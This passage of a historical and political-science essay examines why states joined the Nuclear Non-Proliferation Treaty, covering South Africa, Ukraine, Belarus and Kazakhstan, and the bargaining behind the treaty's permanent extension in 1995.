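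South Africa then took almost two years to join. It wanted to dismantle the bombs before inspectors arrived, and planned to admit making weapons-grade uranium but not weapons. De Klerk also feared that the white right would see membership as a surrender. South Africa signed the treaty on 8 July 1991 and ratified it on 10 July. That day, President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions imposed under the 1986 act. The five conditions for lifting them all concerned apartheid and political freedom, so South Africa could not have met them by joining the treaty. De Klerk did not reveal the bombs until March 1993.

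### The neighbours' accessions

| State | Became a member |
|---|---|
| Botswana | 1969 |
| Swaziland (now Eswatini) | 1969 |
| Lesotho | 1970 |
| Mozambique | September 1990 |
| Zambia | May 1991 |
| Tanzania | May 1991 |
| South Africa | July 1991 |
| Zimbabwe | September 1991 |
| Namibia | 1992 |
| Angola | 1996 |

Five of South Africa's neighbours and near neighbours joined the treaty within about two years of South Africa, much as the reciprocity argument predicts. South Africa encouraged this. *South African Movement towards NPT Signature, 1990–1991* (Möser, 2024) finds that its diplomats widened their plans for joining to include the rest of the region because they hoped for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in southern Africa. *Statement on South Africa's Accession to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Bush, 1991) welcomed the accession of other states in the region.

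But none of these neighbours could have built a bomb, so their promises did not make South Africa much safer. They probably helped De Klerk more at home, where he could present membership as part of a regional settlement. The Cuban withdrawal had made South Africa safer, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that De Klerk cited it when he announced in June 1991 that the country would join. South Africa also did not insist on full reciprocity, since it joined before Zimbabwe and Angola.

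South Africa's neighbours also differed in when they joined. Lesotho, which South Africa surrounds, and Botswana were among the states most exposed to it, yet they joined about twenty years before it did. Tanzania and Zambia had voted against the treaty in 1968, when most African governments were angry about South West Africa. That territory became independent as Namibia in March 1990, which removed the grievance and may explain their later accession just as well as South Africa's disarmament does.

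### Solingen's argument about trade

Egypt and South Africa both joined the treaty while their governments were looking for foreign money and better relations with the West. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) offers a theory of why this might matter. Solingen studies the coalitions that govern "fence-sitters", states that avoid committing to go without nuclear weapons. A coalition that wants to open the economy depends on banks, exporters, foreign investors and skilled workers with ties abroad. Its rivals rely more on protected industries, state employees, arms-buying militaries and nationalist or radical religious movements. Solingen expects coalitions that want to open the economy to accept regional nuclear agreements more readily than their rivals.

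Solingen argues that renouncing nuclear weapons helps governments pursuing economic reform both abroad and at home. Since the 1970s, a state that kept its nuclear intentions unclear has risked losing access to markets, loans and technology, which matters most to those who depend on trade. An ambiguous nuclear programme also supports the state agencies and industries that economic reformers want to cut. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of her later book *Nuclear Logics*, Solingen restates the argument in terms of leaders who seek to stay in power through economic growth and engagement with the world economy.

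Unlike the reciprocity argument, Solingen's does not require a rival to join, so it can explain why Egypt ratified alone. President Anwar Sadat had been inviting foreign investment since 1974 under his *infitah* (opening) policy. His predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, ran a much more closed economy and signed the treaty without ratifying it. But Sadat waited seven years after the opening began to ratify. Solingen also expects reformers to distrust large nuclear programmes, but Sadat wanted eight reactors. Selim notes in *Egypt* that Sadat pursued this plan while many other countries were reducing their commitment to nuclear power. The part of Solingen's theory about access to foreign goods fits Egypt better than the part about shrinking the state.

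The theory helps to explain why similar sanctions had different results under two South African presidents. P. W. Botha kept the nuclear programme in 1985, accepting isolation to preserve white rule, while F. W. de Klerk wanted South Africa to return to the world economy. But a government that values trade has a reason to give up its bombs only if doing so will reopen trade. Until South Africa was also ready to end apartheid, its leaders had good reason to doubt that disarmament would achieve this.

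Solingen objects to explanations based on security because threats often stay much the same while nuclear policies change. She points out that security guarantees played no role in Egypt's or South Africa's decisions, which is a serious problem for a theory based on them. Her broader objection is less convincing for these two countries. Egypt made peace with Israel two years before it ratified the treaty, and Cuban troops were leaving Angola before De Klerk took office. The threat and the economic policy changed at nearly the same time, so we cannot tell from these cases which mattered more.

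### Regional zones and the states that refused

Nuclear-weapon-free zones provide another test of regional motives. Their members ban nuclear weapons from a whole region and ask the nuclear powers to promise not to use such weapons against members. Fuhrmann and Li (2008), in *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, studied all 109 states eligible to join one. They used event-history analysis to estimate how different conditions affect the chance that a state that has not yet ratified will do so in a given year.

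States involved in military conflicts were less likely to ratify, as were states with the resources for a nuclear programme. States that expected future conflict with the nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, perhaps because they valued those powers' promise not to attack them. Fuhrmann and Li found only limited evidence that states joined because of norms or reputation.

The reciprocity argument predicts the result on military conflict, but the result does not prove that states were waiting for their rivals. A state in a dangerous region may refuse to join because it wants to keep the option of building a bomb, whatever its rival signs. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether a rival's ratification made a state more likely to follow. The result also concerns zone treaties, and many of the states eligible for them had already renounced nuclear weapons under the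 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Middle East and South Asia have no nuclear-weapon-free zone, so Fuhrmann and Li's sample leaves out Israel, India and Pakistan, where we would expect reciprocity to matter most. Israel, which has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, has said that it will not be the first country to introduce them to the region and, as Solingen notes, has warned that it would not be the second. Brazil and Argentina showed that rivals could settle the matter between themselves. Their military governments began nuclear cooperation in 1980, and both countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1990s after agreeing to inspect each other.

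Pakistan offered several times to join the treaty if India did. India refused, partly because accepting would have left it without nuclear weapons while neighbouring China had them. China kept its arsenal when it joined in 1992.

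## 1991–1994: Ukraine's accession and the force of status

Unlike China, Ukraine had to give up its nuclear weapons to join the treaty. When it joined in December 1994, it renounced the world's third-largest arsenal, which the Soviet Union had left on its soil three years earlier. Ukraine had no nuclear-armed ally, and the treaty let Russia, the country it feared most, keep nuclear weapons, so neither security guarantees nor regional reciprocity would lead us to expect Ukraine to join. If the wish for good standing can make a state give up something valuable, we should see that effect in Ukraine's decision.

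### How status could move a state

The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee, in *Taking Stock of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, uses social psychology to describe three ways other states' views can lead a government to go without nuclear weapons. In persuasion, its leaders stop wanting the bomb. In social conformity, they may still want it but forgo it because they value other governments' approval or fear their disapproval. In identification, they follow the example of a state that matters to them, because they want to or out of habit.

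Rublee, in *Nonproliferation Norms*, applies this scheme to Japan, Egypt, Libya, Sweden and Germany. *Social psychology can be used to understand nuclear restraint* (2008), a press summary of her work, reports that she sees some identification with the United States in Japan's case but gives more weight to persuasion, because Japanese leaders had formed their own idea of what makes a state successful. She adds that people want to be consistent, so signing the treaty largely closed the nuclear option for Japan. Tanaka's public doubts about ratification in 1974 are hard to reconcile with this last point, and Nixon's private advice to delay is a problem for the identification explanation. Rublee's account better explains why Sato did not want a bomb than why Japan ratified in 1976.

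Persuasion is fairly easy to tell apart from material reward, because a government that no longer wants a bomb does not need to be paid to give it up. Conformity is harder to tell apart, because a government with a bad reputation tends to lose loans and trade as well as respect. South Africa, for example, wanted to end its isolation for the sake of both its economy and its reputation. Status would be a better explanation than material reward if a government tried to join before anyone had offered it anything, if it gave up money to get recognition, or if its officials worried in confidential papers about the country's reputation as well as about sanctions. The reverse would be true if the government moved toward joining soon after a good offer and stalled without one.

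### Weapons that Ukraine could not fire

Ukraine renounced nuclear weapons before it was independent. In July 1990 its parliament, the Rada, declared the republic sovereign within the Soviet Union and promised not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. The promise also had a political purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* quotes the diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko, who said that as a nuclear power Ukraine "could not have full independence". Its nuclear forces would always have depended on Moscow's.

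Ukraine and Belarus, which had their own seats at the United Nations, then tried to join the treaty before its 1990 review conference. The Soviet leadership blocked them, partly because it feared that membership of a prominent treaty would strengthen Ukraine's claim to sovereignty, according to Euromaidan Press' *Was Ukraine's nuclear disarmament a blunder?*. This attempt is the clearest evidence that status motivated Ukraine, because nobody had offered it a reward, and its ambassador to the United Nations later wrote that one aim was to remind the world that the country existed. But the attempt required little sacrifice, since the weapons still belonged to the Soviet army.

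Renouncing nuclear weapons became a larger sacrifice for Ukraine at the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left part of its arsenal there. The weapons in Ukraine consisted of 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 smaller tactical weapons, according to *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022), a history based on archives and interviews in the former Soviet Union and the United States.

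Ukraine could not launch any of the long-range missiles. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union, held that authority, and the command cables ran to Moscow. In April 1992, the head of a firm that designed missile guidance systems told Ukraine's Defence Council that even a "blocking button", which would have let Ukraine stop a launch, would need Russia's consent. But Ukraine took over the administration of the forces that spring, and by mid-1993, Budjeryn found, soldiers who had sworn loyalty to Ukraine were guarding the main warhead stores. Ukraine could therefore make the warheads hard to remove.

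Ukraine had less control over the tactical weapons. In early 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk stopped their transfer to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them, and let it resume in April. According to an earlier article by Budjeryn, Kravchuk learned from journalists' questions in Washington in May that the Russian military had already completed the transfer.

### The parliament's price

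The United States wanted no new nuclear states. It told the former Soviet republics that diplomatic recognition depended on their pledging to disarm and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in December 1991 Ukraine and Belarus made that pledge. The United States also wanted Russia alone to take over START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected. They had some leverage because they could keep American inspectors away from the missiles on their territory. In May 1992 all three signed a protocol in Lisbon that made them parties to START alongside Russia. Article V of the protocol obliged them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time".

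The Rada still had to approve the protocol. In September 1992 Yuri Kostenko, the environment minister and a leading member of the Rada, presented its conditions in Washington. He wanted recognition that Ukraine owned the weapons, American money to dismantle them, the return of their uranium and plutonium for use or sale, and strong security guarantees from the nuclear powers.

Ukraine claimed ownership of the warheads partly because it wanted to be treated as Russia's equal. Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place in the treaty simply by sending other governments a diplomatic note. In December 1992 the Ukrainian foreign ministry argued that the country owned every component of the warheads, although it had chosen not to take control of them. Ukraine also wanted money, and it could expect payment only for something it owned. Budjeryn reports that in April 1993 Yeltsin agreed to discuss compensation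 for the uranium in the long-range weapons, as a gesture of goodwill and not as Ukraine's right. Ukraine continued to insist on ownership, seemingly out of concern for status, but it also had a financial reason to hold out because Yeltsin's offer excluded the tactical weapons already in Russia.

In June 1993 Dmytro Pavlychko, who chaired the Rada's foreign relations committee, called the treaty discriminatory. He wanted to keep 46 Ukrainian-made missiles for a time, as did the prime minister, Leonid Kuchma, who had once run the factory that built them. Both expected Ukraine to disarm eventually. Volodymyr Tolubko, a retired missile general in the Rada, was one of the few people who openly wanted a lasting deterrent, and he proposed operating it jointly with Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Russia would agree only in return for a close political and military union, which most Ukrainian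 leaders were trying to avoid.

On 18 November 1993 the Rada approved START but rejected Article V. It offered to reconsider if Ukraine received security guarantees and compensation. American diplomats stepped up their efforts, and on 14 January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Under a secret annex, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations to pay for the material in all the warheads, including the tactical ones. The United States would cover the cost through its programme for buying uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons. It had also set aside $175 million in 1992 to help Ukraine disarm.

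The Rada then dropped its conditions on START but still did not agree to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kuchma became president in July 1994, and in August he visited a missile base and said he would keep the 46 missiles with conventional warheads. But Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed large loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had the most influence. When the American arms-control official Thomas Graham came to Kyiv in September to urge Ukraine to join what he called the "club of civilization", he found that its leaders had already decided to join.

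Ukraine's leaders wanted the security promises made to their country set out in a separate document signed at the highest level, and the United States agreed. On 16 November 1994 the Rada voted to join the treaty. Its law still called Ukraine the owner of the nuclear weapons on its territory. Under the law, Ukraine would also treat force, the threat of force or economic coercion by a nuclear state as an extraordinary event that permits withdrawal under Article X.

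Kuchma signed the Budapest Memorandum with the leaders of the United States, Britain and Russia on 5 December 1994, and Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day. Budjeryn, in *The Breach*, describes the memorandum's promises as positive and negative security assurances, or pledges to help Ukraine against nuclear threats and not to use nuclear weapons against it. The memorandum also repeated existing commitments to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from force, and added a duty to consult if questions arose. The Ukrainian and Russian versions used a word that means "guarantees", but no government had promised to defend Ukraine. Ukraine's leaders knew the commitments were weak long before Russia broke them in 2014 and 2022.

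### Belarus and Kazakhstan

| | Belarus | Kazakhstan | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in 1991 | 81 | 104 | 176 |
| Warheads on those missiles | 81 | 1,040 | 1,240 |
| First formal pledge to give up nuclear weapons | July 1990 | May 1992 | July 1990 |
| Main demands | None before its vote | American protection, and whatever Ukraine obtained | Ownership, compensation, security guarantees |
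| Parliament's vote to join | February 1993 | December 1993 | November 1994 |

Belarus is the best evidence that persuasion mattered. Chernobyl had contaminated about a fifth of its territory, and its parliament voted to join without asking for payment or protection. The foreign minister, Petr Kravchanka, told the deputies that ratification would improve the country's international standing. The United States promised Belarus $59 million in disarmament aid in July 1993, five months after the vote. James Goodby, who negotiated the aid, said getting Belarus to disarm was like "kicking open an open door". But Belarus had close military ties with Russia, and most of its deputies did not regard Russia as a threat.

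Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, argued that his country was already a nuclear-weapon state. The treaty's definition requires a nuclear explosion before 1967, and the Soviet Union had been testing bombs in Kazakhstan since 1949. By the spring of 1992 he was claiming only a "temporary" nuclear status. The American secretary of state, James Baker, told him that the treaty had no such category. Nazarbayev went to Washington in May hoping for a promise of American protection. He got only the assurances available to every non-nuclear member, but he dropped his claim to nuclear status. He had also come to sign an agreement with Chevron, which wanted to invest $50 billion in a Kazakh oil field over forty years. A few days earlier, Kazakhstan had joined a collective security treaty with Russia, and Nazarbayev told critics at home that Russia's nuclear umbrella was their best protection.

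Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all wanted international respect, so status alone does not explain why Ukraine took longest to join. Security explains the delay better, because Belarus and Kazakhstan could accept Russia as an ally, while Ukraine wanted protection against Russia and could not get it from anyone.

### What the treaty added to the pressure

Budjeryn, in *The Power of the NPT*, argues that the treaty itself affected these decisions in four ways. First, it set nuclear weapons apart from Soviet conventional arms, which the republics could inherit without dispute. Second, it recognised only two kinds of state, which left no place for a "temporary" nuclear state or for one that owned weapons it did not control. Third, the norm against new nuclear states meant that politicians had to justify keeping the weapons but not giving them up. Fourth, the norm made threats from the United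 States and Russia look legitimate. Without it, a demand that Ukraine hand its weapons to Russia might have seemed arbitrary and provoked a backlash.

Ukraine's internal papers give this argument some support. In February 1993 the foreign ministry warned the country's leaders that keeping the weapons would make Ukraine a "violator of the international nonproliferation regime". Ukraine could not have broken a treaty it had not joined, but its own diplomats were already judging it by the treaty's standard. The politicians who wanted to delay also kept promising to disarm eventually, as we would expect if it was up to them to justify the delay. But in July the ministry also warned of isolation and sanctions, so it feared material losses as well as damage to Ukraine's reputation.

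The claim about categories is less convincing. The treaty does not specify which successor inherits a nuclear-weapon state's rights when that state breaks up. Kazakhstan's reading of the definition was self-serving but not absurd, since the early Soviet tests had taken place there. It failed because the United States and Russia rejected it, while other governments accepted Russia's claim without dispute. Budjeryn partly allows for this when she says that norms depend on states to interpret and enforce them, but here the two most powerful states interpreting the treaty had a strong interest in the outcome.

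The main rival explanation is that Ukraine gave up weapons it could not use, under pressure from Washington and Moscow, in return for fuel and money. Volodymyr Horbulin, Kuchma's national security adviser, supports much of this account. He later wrote that Ukraine had neither the money nor the time to turn the arsenal into its own deterrent, and that the main benefit of disarming was cooperation with the West. The joint American and Russian pressure also fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which the great powers share enforcement.

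Lack of control explains why so few Ukrainians proposed a lasting deterrent, but not why Ukraine joined the treaty, because weapons that a country cannot fire may still be worth keeping as a bargaining chip. Sinovets and Budjeryn stress that for several years it was far from certain that Ukraine would give the weapons up. That uncertainty would be strange if lack of control had decided the outcome.

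Pressure and compensation explain the timing much better than status does. The norm was the same in November 1993, when the Rada refused to join, as a year later, when it agreed. In between, Ukraine obtained reactor fuel and the promise of a security document, and its economy became more dependent on Western help. But compensation cannot explain why Ukraine tried to join in 1990, or why Belarus voted to join without asking for anything.

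According to *Rethinking the Budapest Memorandum from the Perspective of Ukrainian-Russian Relations*, Sagan gives most weight to international norms and to Ukraine's wish to look like a good international citizen. This seems too strong for a government that bargained for two years over compensation. Budjeryn argues more modestly that without the treaty, joint American and Russian pressure might have backfired, especially in Ukraine, and that disarmament there might have taken longer and required more effort from the United States. This fits the evidence better, because the wish for good standing made Ukraine more willing to give up the weapons, but the Rada voted to join only after it was offered something in return.

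### Whether the treaty makes the bomb prestigious

Under the treaty's cut-off date, only five states can lawfully possess nuclear weapons, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. A government that cares about its rank could reasonably conclude that great powers have bombs and that joining means accepting a lower place. Some officials in Kazakhstan reasoned this way, and a foreign ministry memorandum of April 1992 argued that temporary nuclear status would give the country influence over world affairs "alongside leading powers". American diplomacy encouraged such thinking. High-level delegations visited capitals that Western governments had previously ignored and asked first about the warheads. Some leaders concluded that weapons so important to the United States must be important to them too. In Ukraine, the wish to be Russia's equal delayed accession, so concern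 for status worked against the treaty as well as for it.

The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a bomb before 1967, so a state that builds or keeps one after that date does not gain the legal standing of France or China. In the early 1990s, such a state was more likely to be compared with North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Libya, which American officials called rogue or outlaw states. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine wanted to be accepted as respectable new countries, and Budjeryn thinks this mattered to them along with the material rewards.

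This reply depends on other governments continuing to treat states that acquired nuclear weapons late as suspect. Budjeryn therefore criticises the 2005 US-India civil nuclear deal, because it weakened the treaty's position as the only legitimate basis for having nuclear weapons. The deal also gave other governments a reason to think they might eventually be forgiven too.

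## 1995: why members made the treaty permanent

Ukraine joined the treaty in December 1994, four months before the members met in New York to decide how long it should last. The treaty's original 25-year term was about to expire. The non-nuclear-weapon states outnumbered the nuclear-weapon states 173 to 5, so they could have refused to extend the treaty unless the five agreed to disarm by a certain date. Instead, on 11 May 1995, the conference made the treaty permanent without a vote or a deadline for disarmament.

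If states had given up nuclear weapons in return for the disarmament promised in Article VI, we would expect them to be reluctant to surrender their main means of getting it.

### Three ways to extend the treaty

Article X.2 allowed the conference to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for a series of fixed periods. The decision needed a majority of all 178 members, so at least 90 had to support it regardless of how many attended.

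Extending the treaty for one more fixed period was the riskiest choice, because most lawyers thought the treaty would end when that period did. Only Nigeria proposed this option, and even Nigeria did not want the treaty to lapse, according to ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), an observer's account of the conference.

With a series of periods, the treaty could either end after each period unless a majority voted to renew it, or continue unless a majority voted to stop it. The first version would give critics much more leverage, because they could end the treaty by preventing a majority. Indonesia led a group of eleven members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which consisted of 112 mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances. The eleven, including Iran, Malaysia, Nigeria and North Korea, proposed a series of 25-year periods, but chose the version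 in which the treaty would continue by default.

By ACRONYM's count, the 116 governments that gave opening speeches took these positions:

| Position | Governments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite and unconditional extension | United States, Russia, Britain, France and others | 35 |
| Indefinite extension, without the word "unconditional" | Zambia and others | 43 |
| One fixed period | Nigeria | 1 |
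| A series of fixed periods | Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Papua New Guinea, Thailand | 5 |
| 25 more years, then the same three options again | Venezuela, Kenya | 2 |
| Either indefinite or a series of periods of at least 25 years | China | 1 |
| A "long term" extension | Sri Lanka | 1 |
| No indefinite extension while Israel stays outside | Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Libya, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria | 7 |
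| Against indefinite extension, with no alternative | | 3 |
| No stated preference | | 18 |

Many governments left out the word "unconditional" because they feared that the nuclear powers would take it as permission to carry on as before. Ireland, Switzerland and the Philippines strongly criticized parts of the treaty's record but still wanted it made permanent. Australia, Canada and Sweden argued that a permanent treaty was the best way to promote disarmament.

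### How the majority formed

The result had looked much less certain a few months earlier. In *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco (2021) reports that most members at first opposed extension, presumably meaning permanent extension, since hardly anyone wanted the treaty to end. In *Extending the NPT?*, Onderco and Nuti (2020) brought former negotiators together to compare their memories with declassified documents. They found that Western governments knew they lacked the votes, and concentrated on lobbying tactics with little thought to what they might offer in return.

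Low attendance was a danger, because an absent member in effect counted as a vote against. Only 84 of about 140 members had come to the 1990 review conference, so a decision there would have needed votes from more than 70 of them. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes how the United States dealt with this. It proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states had permanent missions, and encouraged several Pacific microstates to join the treaty so that they could vote. The US Department of Energy, which produces American nuclear weapons, paid for a representative of Palau to fly in.

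American diplomats lobbied the non-aligned governments one at a time to keep them from acting as a group. President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and Mexico. The United States had just rescued Mexico's economy with a large aid package, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher mentioned this shortly before the conference. Onderco and Nuti's participants recalled that the White House asked the leaders of Mexico and Venezuela to silence or remove the heads of their delegations. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in the final week and blamed outside pressure on his government. Mexico had wanted to attach a list of disarmament measures to any extension. It kept the list but agreed to make the treaty permanent.

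Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, during the second week of the conference. The movement's leaders asked the 97 governments present to support extending the treaty for renewable 25-year periods, but many had already promised to support making it permanent. Benin and several other African countries led the opposition to the leaders' proposal, and the meeting ended without a common position.

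Canada was meanwhile collecting sponsors for a one-sentence resolution to continue the treaty indefinitely. It had fewer than 90 in the middle of the third week, but 104 by the deadline on 5 May, enough to win a vote. Sweden and New Zealand signed only at the end, and South Africa never did. Some governments worried that Canada would use the list to cut short the talks about what the nuclear powers should promise. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which lobbied against a permanent treaty, saw Canada as a "relatively benign cover" for those powers.

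South Africa had unusual influence because it had dismantled its own bombs and because Nelson Mandela's government was widely admired. On 19 April its foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, told the conference that South Africa supported a permanent treaty in principle. He proposed that members also adopt a set of principles, as a "yardstick" for progress on disarmament, and hold more thorough reviews. Some non-aligned governments called this a betrayal. South Africa had earlier tried to win support for renewable 25-year periods. According to ACRONYM, it changed its mind less than a month before the conference, after that effort had failed and the United States and others had made almost weekly diplomatic appeals.

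The former negotiators disagreed about where the idea for the principles came from. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian diplomat, said he and a South African colleague, Peter Goosen, first discussed it at a pool table in an English manor house and finished a draft the day before the conference. Abdul Minty, a South African official close to Mandela's government, replied that it came from a debate he had led within that government. If Jurschewsky is right, Canada, a close American ally, helped write the compromise that other non-aligned states later accepted as South Africa's.

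### The package

The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid a vote. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, Dhanapala and Rydell (2005) explain that a public split could have weakened the treaty even if the majority had won. The supporters of a permanent treaty were nervous about voting too. Members could not agree whether to hold a secret ballot, and even some governments ready to support a permanent treaty wanted one. This suggests that at least some of them resented having to vote with the United States watching.

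Dhanapala negotiated with about 25 governments, which agreed on three linked decisions. One made the treaty permanent. Another strengthened the reviews by adding longer preparatory meetings, at which members would discuss disarmament and other matters of substance as well as procedure. In the *Principles and Objectives*, which grew out of South Africa's proposal, members called for three steps on disarmament:

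- a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be completed by 1996;
- negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium, for weapons;
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals.

The document's only target date was 1996, which France accepted reluctantly. France and China also refused to promise to stop nuclear testing before then.

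Only the decision to extend the treaty was legally binding. The nuclear-weapon states insisted that it not depend on the other two decisions, so members could not undo it if the promises in them were broken. Indonesia obtained cross-references between the three texts, which gave members grounds for complaint but no legal remedy.

The Arab states cared more about Israel than about the American and Russian arsenals. Egypt knew it could not stop the majority, but it could demand a vote, which by then almost everyone wanted to avoid. It insisted that the conference either vote on both the extension and a Middle East resolution or adopt both without a vote. The United States would not let the resolution name Israel, so Egypt refused to sponsor it. The United States sponsored it instead, with Britain and Russia. According to Onderco and Nuti's participants, Britain and Russia agreed to do so before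 they had seen the text. The resolution called on all states in the region to join the treaty and to work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The extension decision stated only that a majority of members supported a permanent treaty, so governments outside that majority could let it pass without endorsing it. On 11 May Dhanapala put each text to the conference in turn, and nobody objected. In speeches immediately afterwards, Malaysia denied there had been a consensus, Nigeria said it could not support the decision, and Iran called the extension "conditional". The conference then failed to agree on a final declaration about the treaty's record, chiefly because members disagreed about disarmament.

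### Resolution 984

The nuclear-weapon states had made one concession before the conference began. On 11 April the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 984, in which all five gave security assurances together for the first time. They repeated the offer of help made in Resolution 255 in 1968 and added provisions for medical and humanitarian aid. They also declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members. China made no exceptions, but the other four made one for a state that joined another nuclear power in attacking them or their allies.

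These pledges were closer to what India and other states had asked for in the 1960s, but they were not a treaty, and the non-aligned states kept asking for a binding agreement. Onderco and Nuti learned from the former negotiators that the United States had been willing to consider binding pledges not to attack non-nuclear members if it needed them to win the extension. It never had to offer them, so the non-nuclear members gave up their leverage and got less than the United States might have conceded.

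### What became of the promises

At the review conferences of 2000 and 2010, members agreed on further steps towards disarmament. The nuclear powers have kept few of these promises in full.

| Agreed in | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A test-ban treaty by 1996 | Negotiators finished it in 1996, but it is not in force |
| 1995 | Negotiations on a ban on fissile material for weapons | None had begun by 2024 |
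| 1995 | Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The zone does not exist, and Israel remains outside the treaty |
| 2000 | Thirteen steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals, entry into force of the START II arms treaty and preservation of the treaty limiting missile defences | START II never entered into force, and the United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 |
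| 2010 | A 64-point action plan, and a conference in 2012 on the Middle East zone | An American-Russian treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and expired in February 2026; the 2012 conference did not take place |

Even the test ban may have been a small concession by the nuclear powers. Craig and colleagues point out that by the mid-1990s these states already had enough data from earlier tests to maintain their weapons, so a ban would mainly hold back newcomers. France and China still tested weapons shortly after the conference.

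The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1990s and has about 12,000 in 2026, nearly nine-tenths of them American or Russian. But the United States and Russia began these cuts at the end of the Cold War, before the extension, and for their own reasons, so it is hard to credit Article VI with much of the reduction. China is now enlarging its arsenal, and the expiry of New START, less than three months before the 2026 review conference, left no treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals.

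### Pressure, or reluctance to risk the treaty

Craig and colleagues argue that the United States pressed the other members into giving up their leverage. During the Cold War, a non-aligned government could respond to American pressure by moving closer to Moscow, but by 1995 it no longer had that choice. They see the promises about disarmament as mainly a way for the losing side to save face. Mexico's ambassador, Miguel Marín-Bosch, called the lobbying a campaign of "friendly persuasion".

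Onderco doubts that even a superpower could have succeeded through coercion or persuasion alone, and stresses the help the United States received from its many partners. Onderco and Nuti accept that there was some arm-twisting but think the nuclear powers also made significant concessions. Craig and colleagues reply that the United States had so many willing partners because it was so dominant.

Another possibility is that members never wanted disarmament enough to put the treaty at risk. Nzo told the conference that ending the treaty was not acceptable, and even the eleven states behind Indonesia's proposal wanted it to continue by default. Many small delegations worried more about local problems, such as pollution from uranium mining, than about the nuclear powers' arsenals.

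A simple inequality helps to separate these explanations. Let *D* be the value that a state places on disarmament and *T* the value that it places on the treaty. Suppose that a threat to block the extension would raise the chance of disarmament by *p* and the chance of the treaty's collapse by *q*, and would anger the United States at a cost of *s*. The state should make the threat only if

*pD* > *qT* + *s*.

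If Craig and colleagues are right, *s* was large, and if members cared little about disarmament, *D* was small. But *p* was probably very small as well. The nuclear powers were unlikely to give up their arsenals to save the treaty. Thomas Graham, who later led the American campaign, had also argued in 1989 that the treaty would stay in force even if the conference reached no decision. A government that believed him would have expected its threat to achieve nothing, so it could have seen no point in holding out even if it cared deeply about disarmament.

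Pressure explains Mexico's and Venezuela's behaviour well, and perhaps the timing of South Africa's decision, but it explains the majority as a whole less convincingly. Of the 116 opening speeches, 78 supported a permanent treaty before the package existed, which weakens Craig and colleagues' claim that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states. Lobbying had certainly won over some of these governments in advance, but others had good reasons of their own. Italy, which had fought for a limited term in the 1960s, told the conference that the main danger was no longer the arms race but the spread of nuclear weapons to more states and to terrorists. It would have wanted to prevent that even without American pressure.

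Still, members did want something on disarmament. The former negotiators thought that the sponsors of Canada's resolution might not have voted for it without the accompanying promises. But the sponsors accepted an extension that would stand even if the nuclear powers broke every promise. That would have been a very strange choice if disarmament had been their main reason for joining. Article VI is therefore a weak explanation of why states belong to the treaty, although it explains more about how they behave as members.

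### Refusing further obligations

Scheinman, a former American non-proliferation envoy, finds no direct evidence that progress or setbacks in arms control have changed which states seek nuclear weapons. Iran and North Korea sped up their secret programmes in the 1990s and 2000s, while the United States and Russia were making deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. But he finds that slow disarmament makes members less willing to accept new duties. Many non-nuclear-weapon states argue that they should not have to do more until the nuclear powers do.

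The main example is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement introduced in 1997 that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access so they can look for hidden nuclear work. The United States and others have tried for years to make it the legal standard for inspections or a condition of nuclear trade, but have failed. Proposals to discourage abuse of the withdrawal clause and to limit the spread of uranium enrichment and plutonium separation have met the same resistance.

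Refusing stricter inspections is a much safer form of protest than leaving the treaty or threatening to block its extension. A state that refuses them keeps the benefit of its neighbours' promises not to build a bomb, gives up nothing it already has, and denies the nuclear powers something they want. Since members gave up their vote on the treaty's future in 1995, they have had few other ways to put pressure on the nuclear powers.

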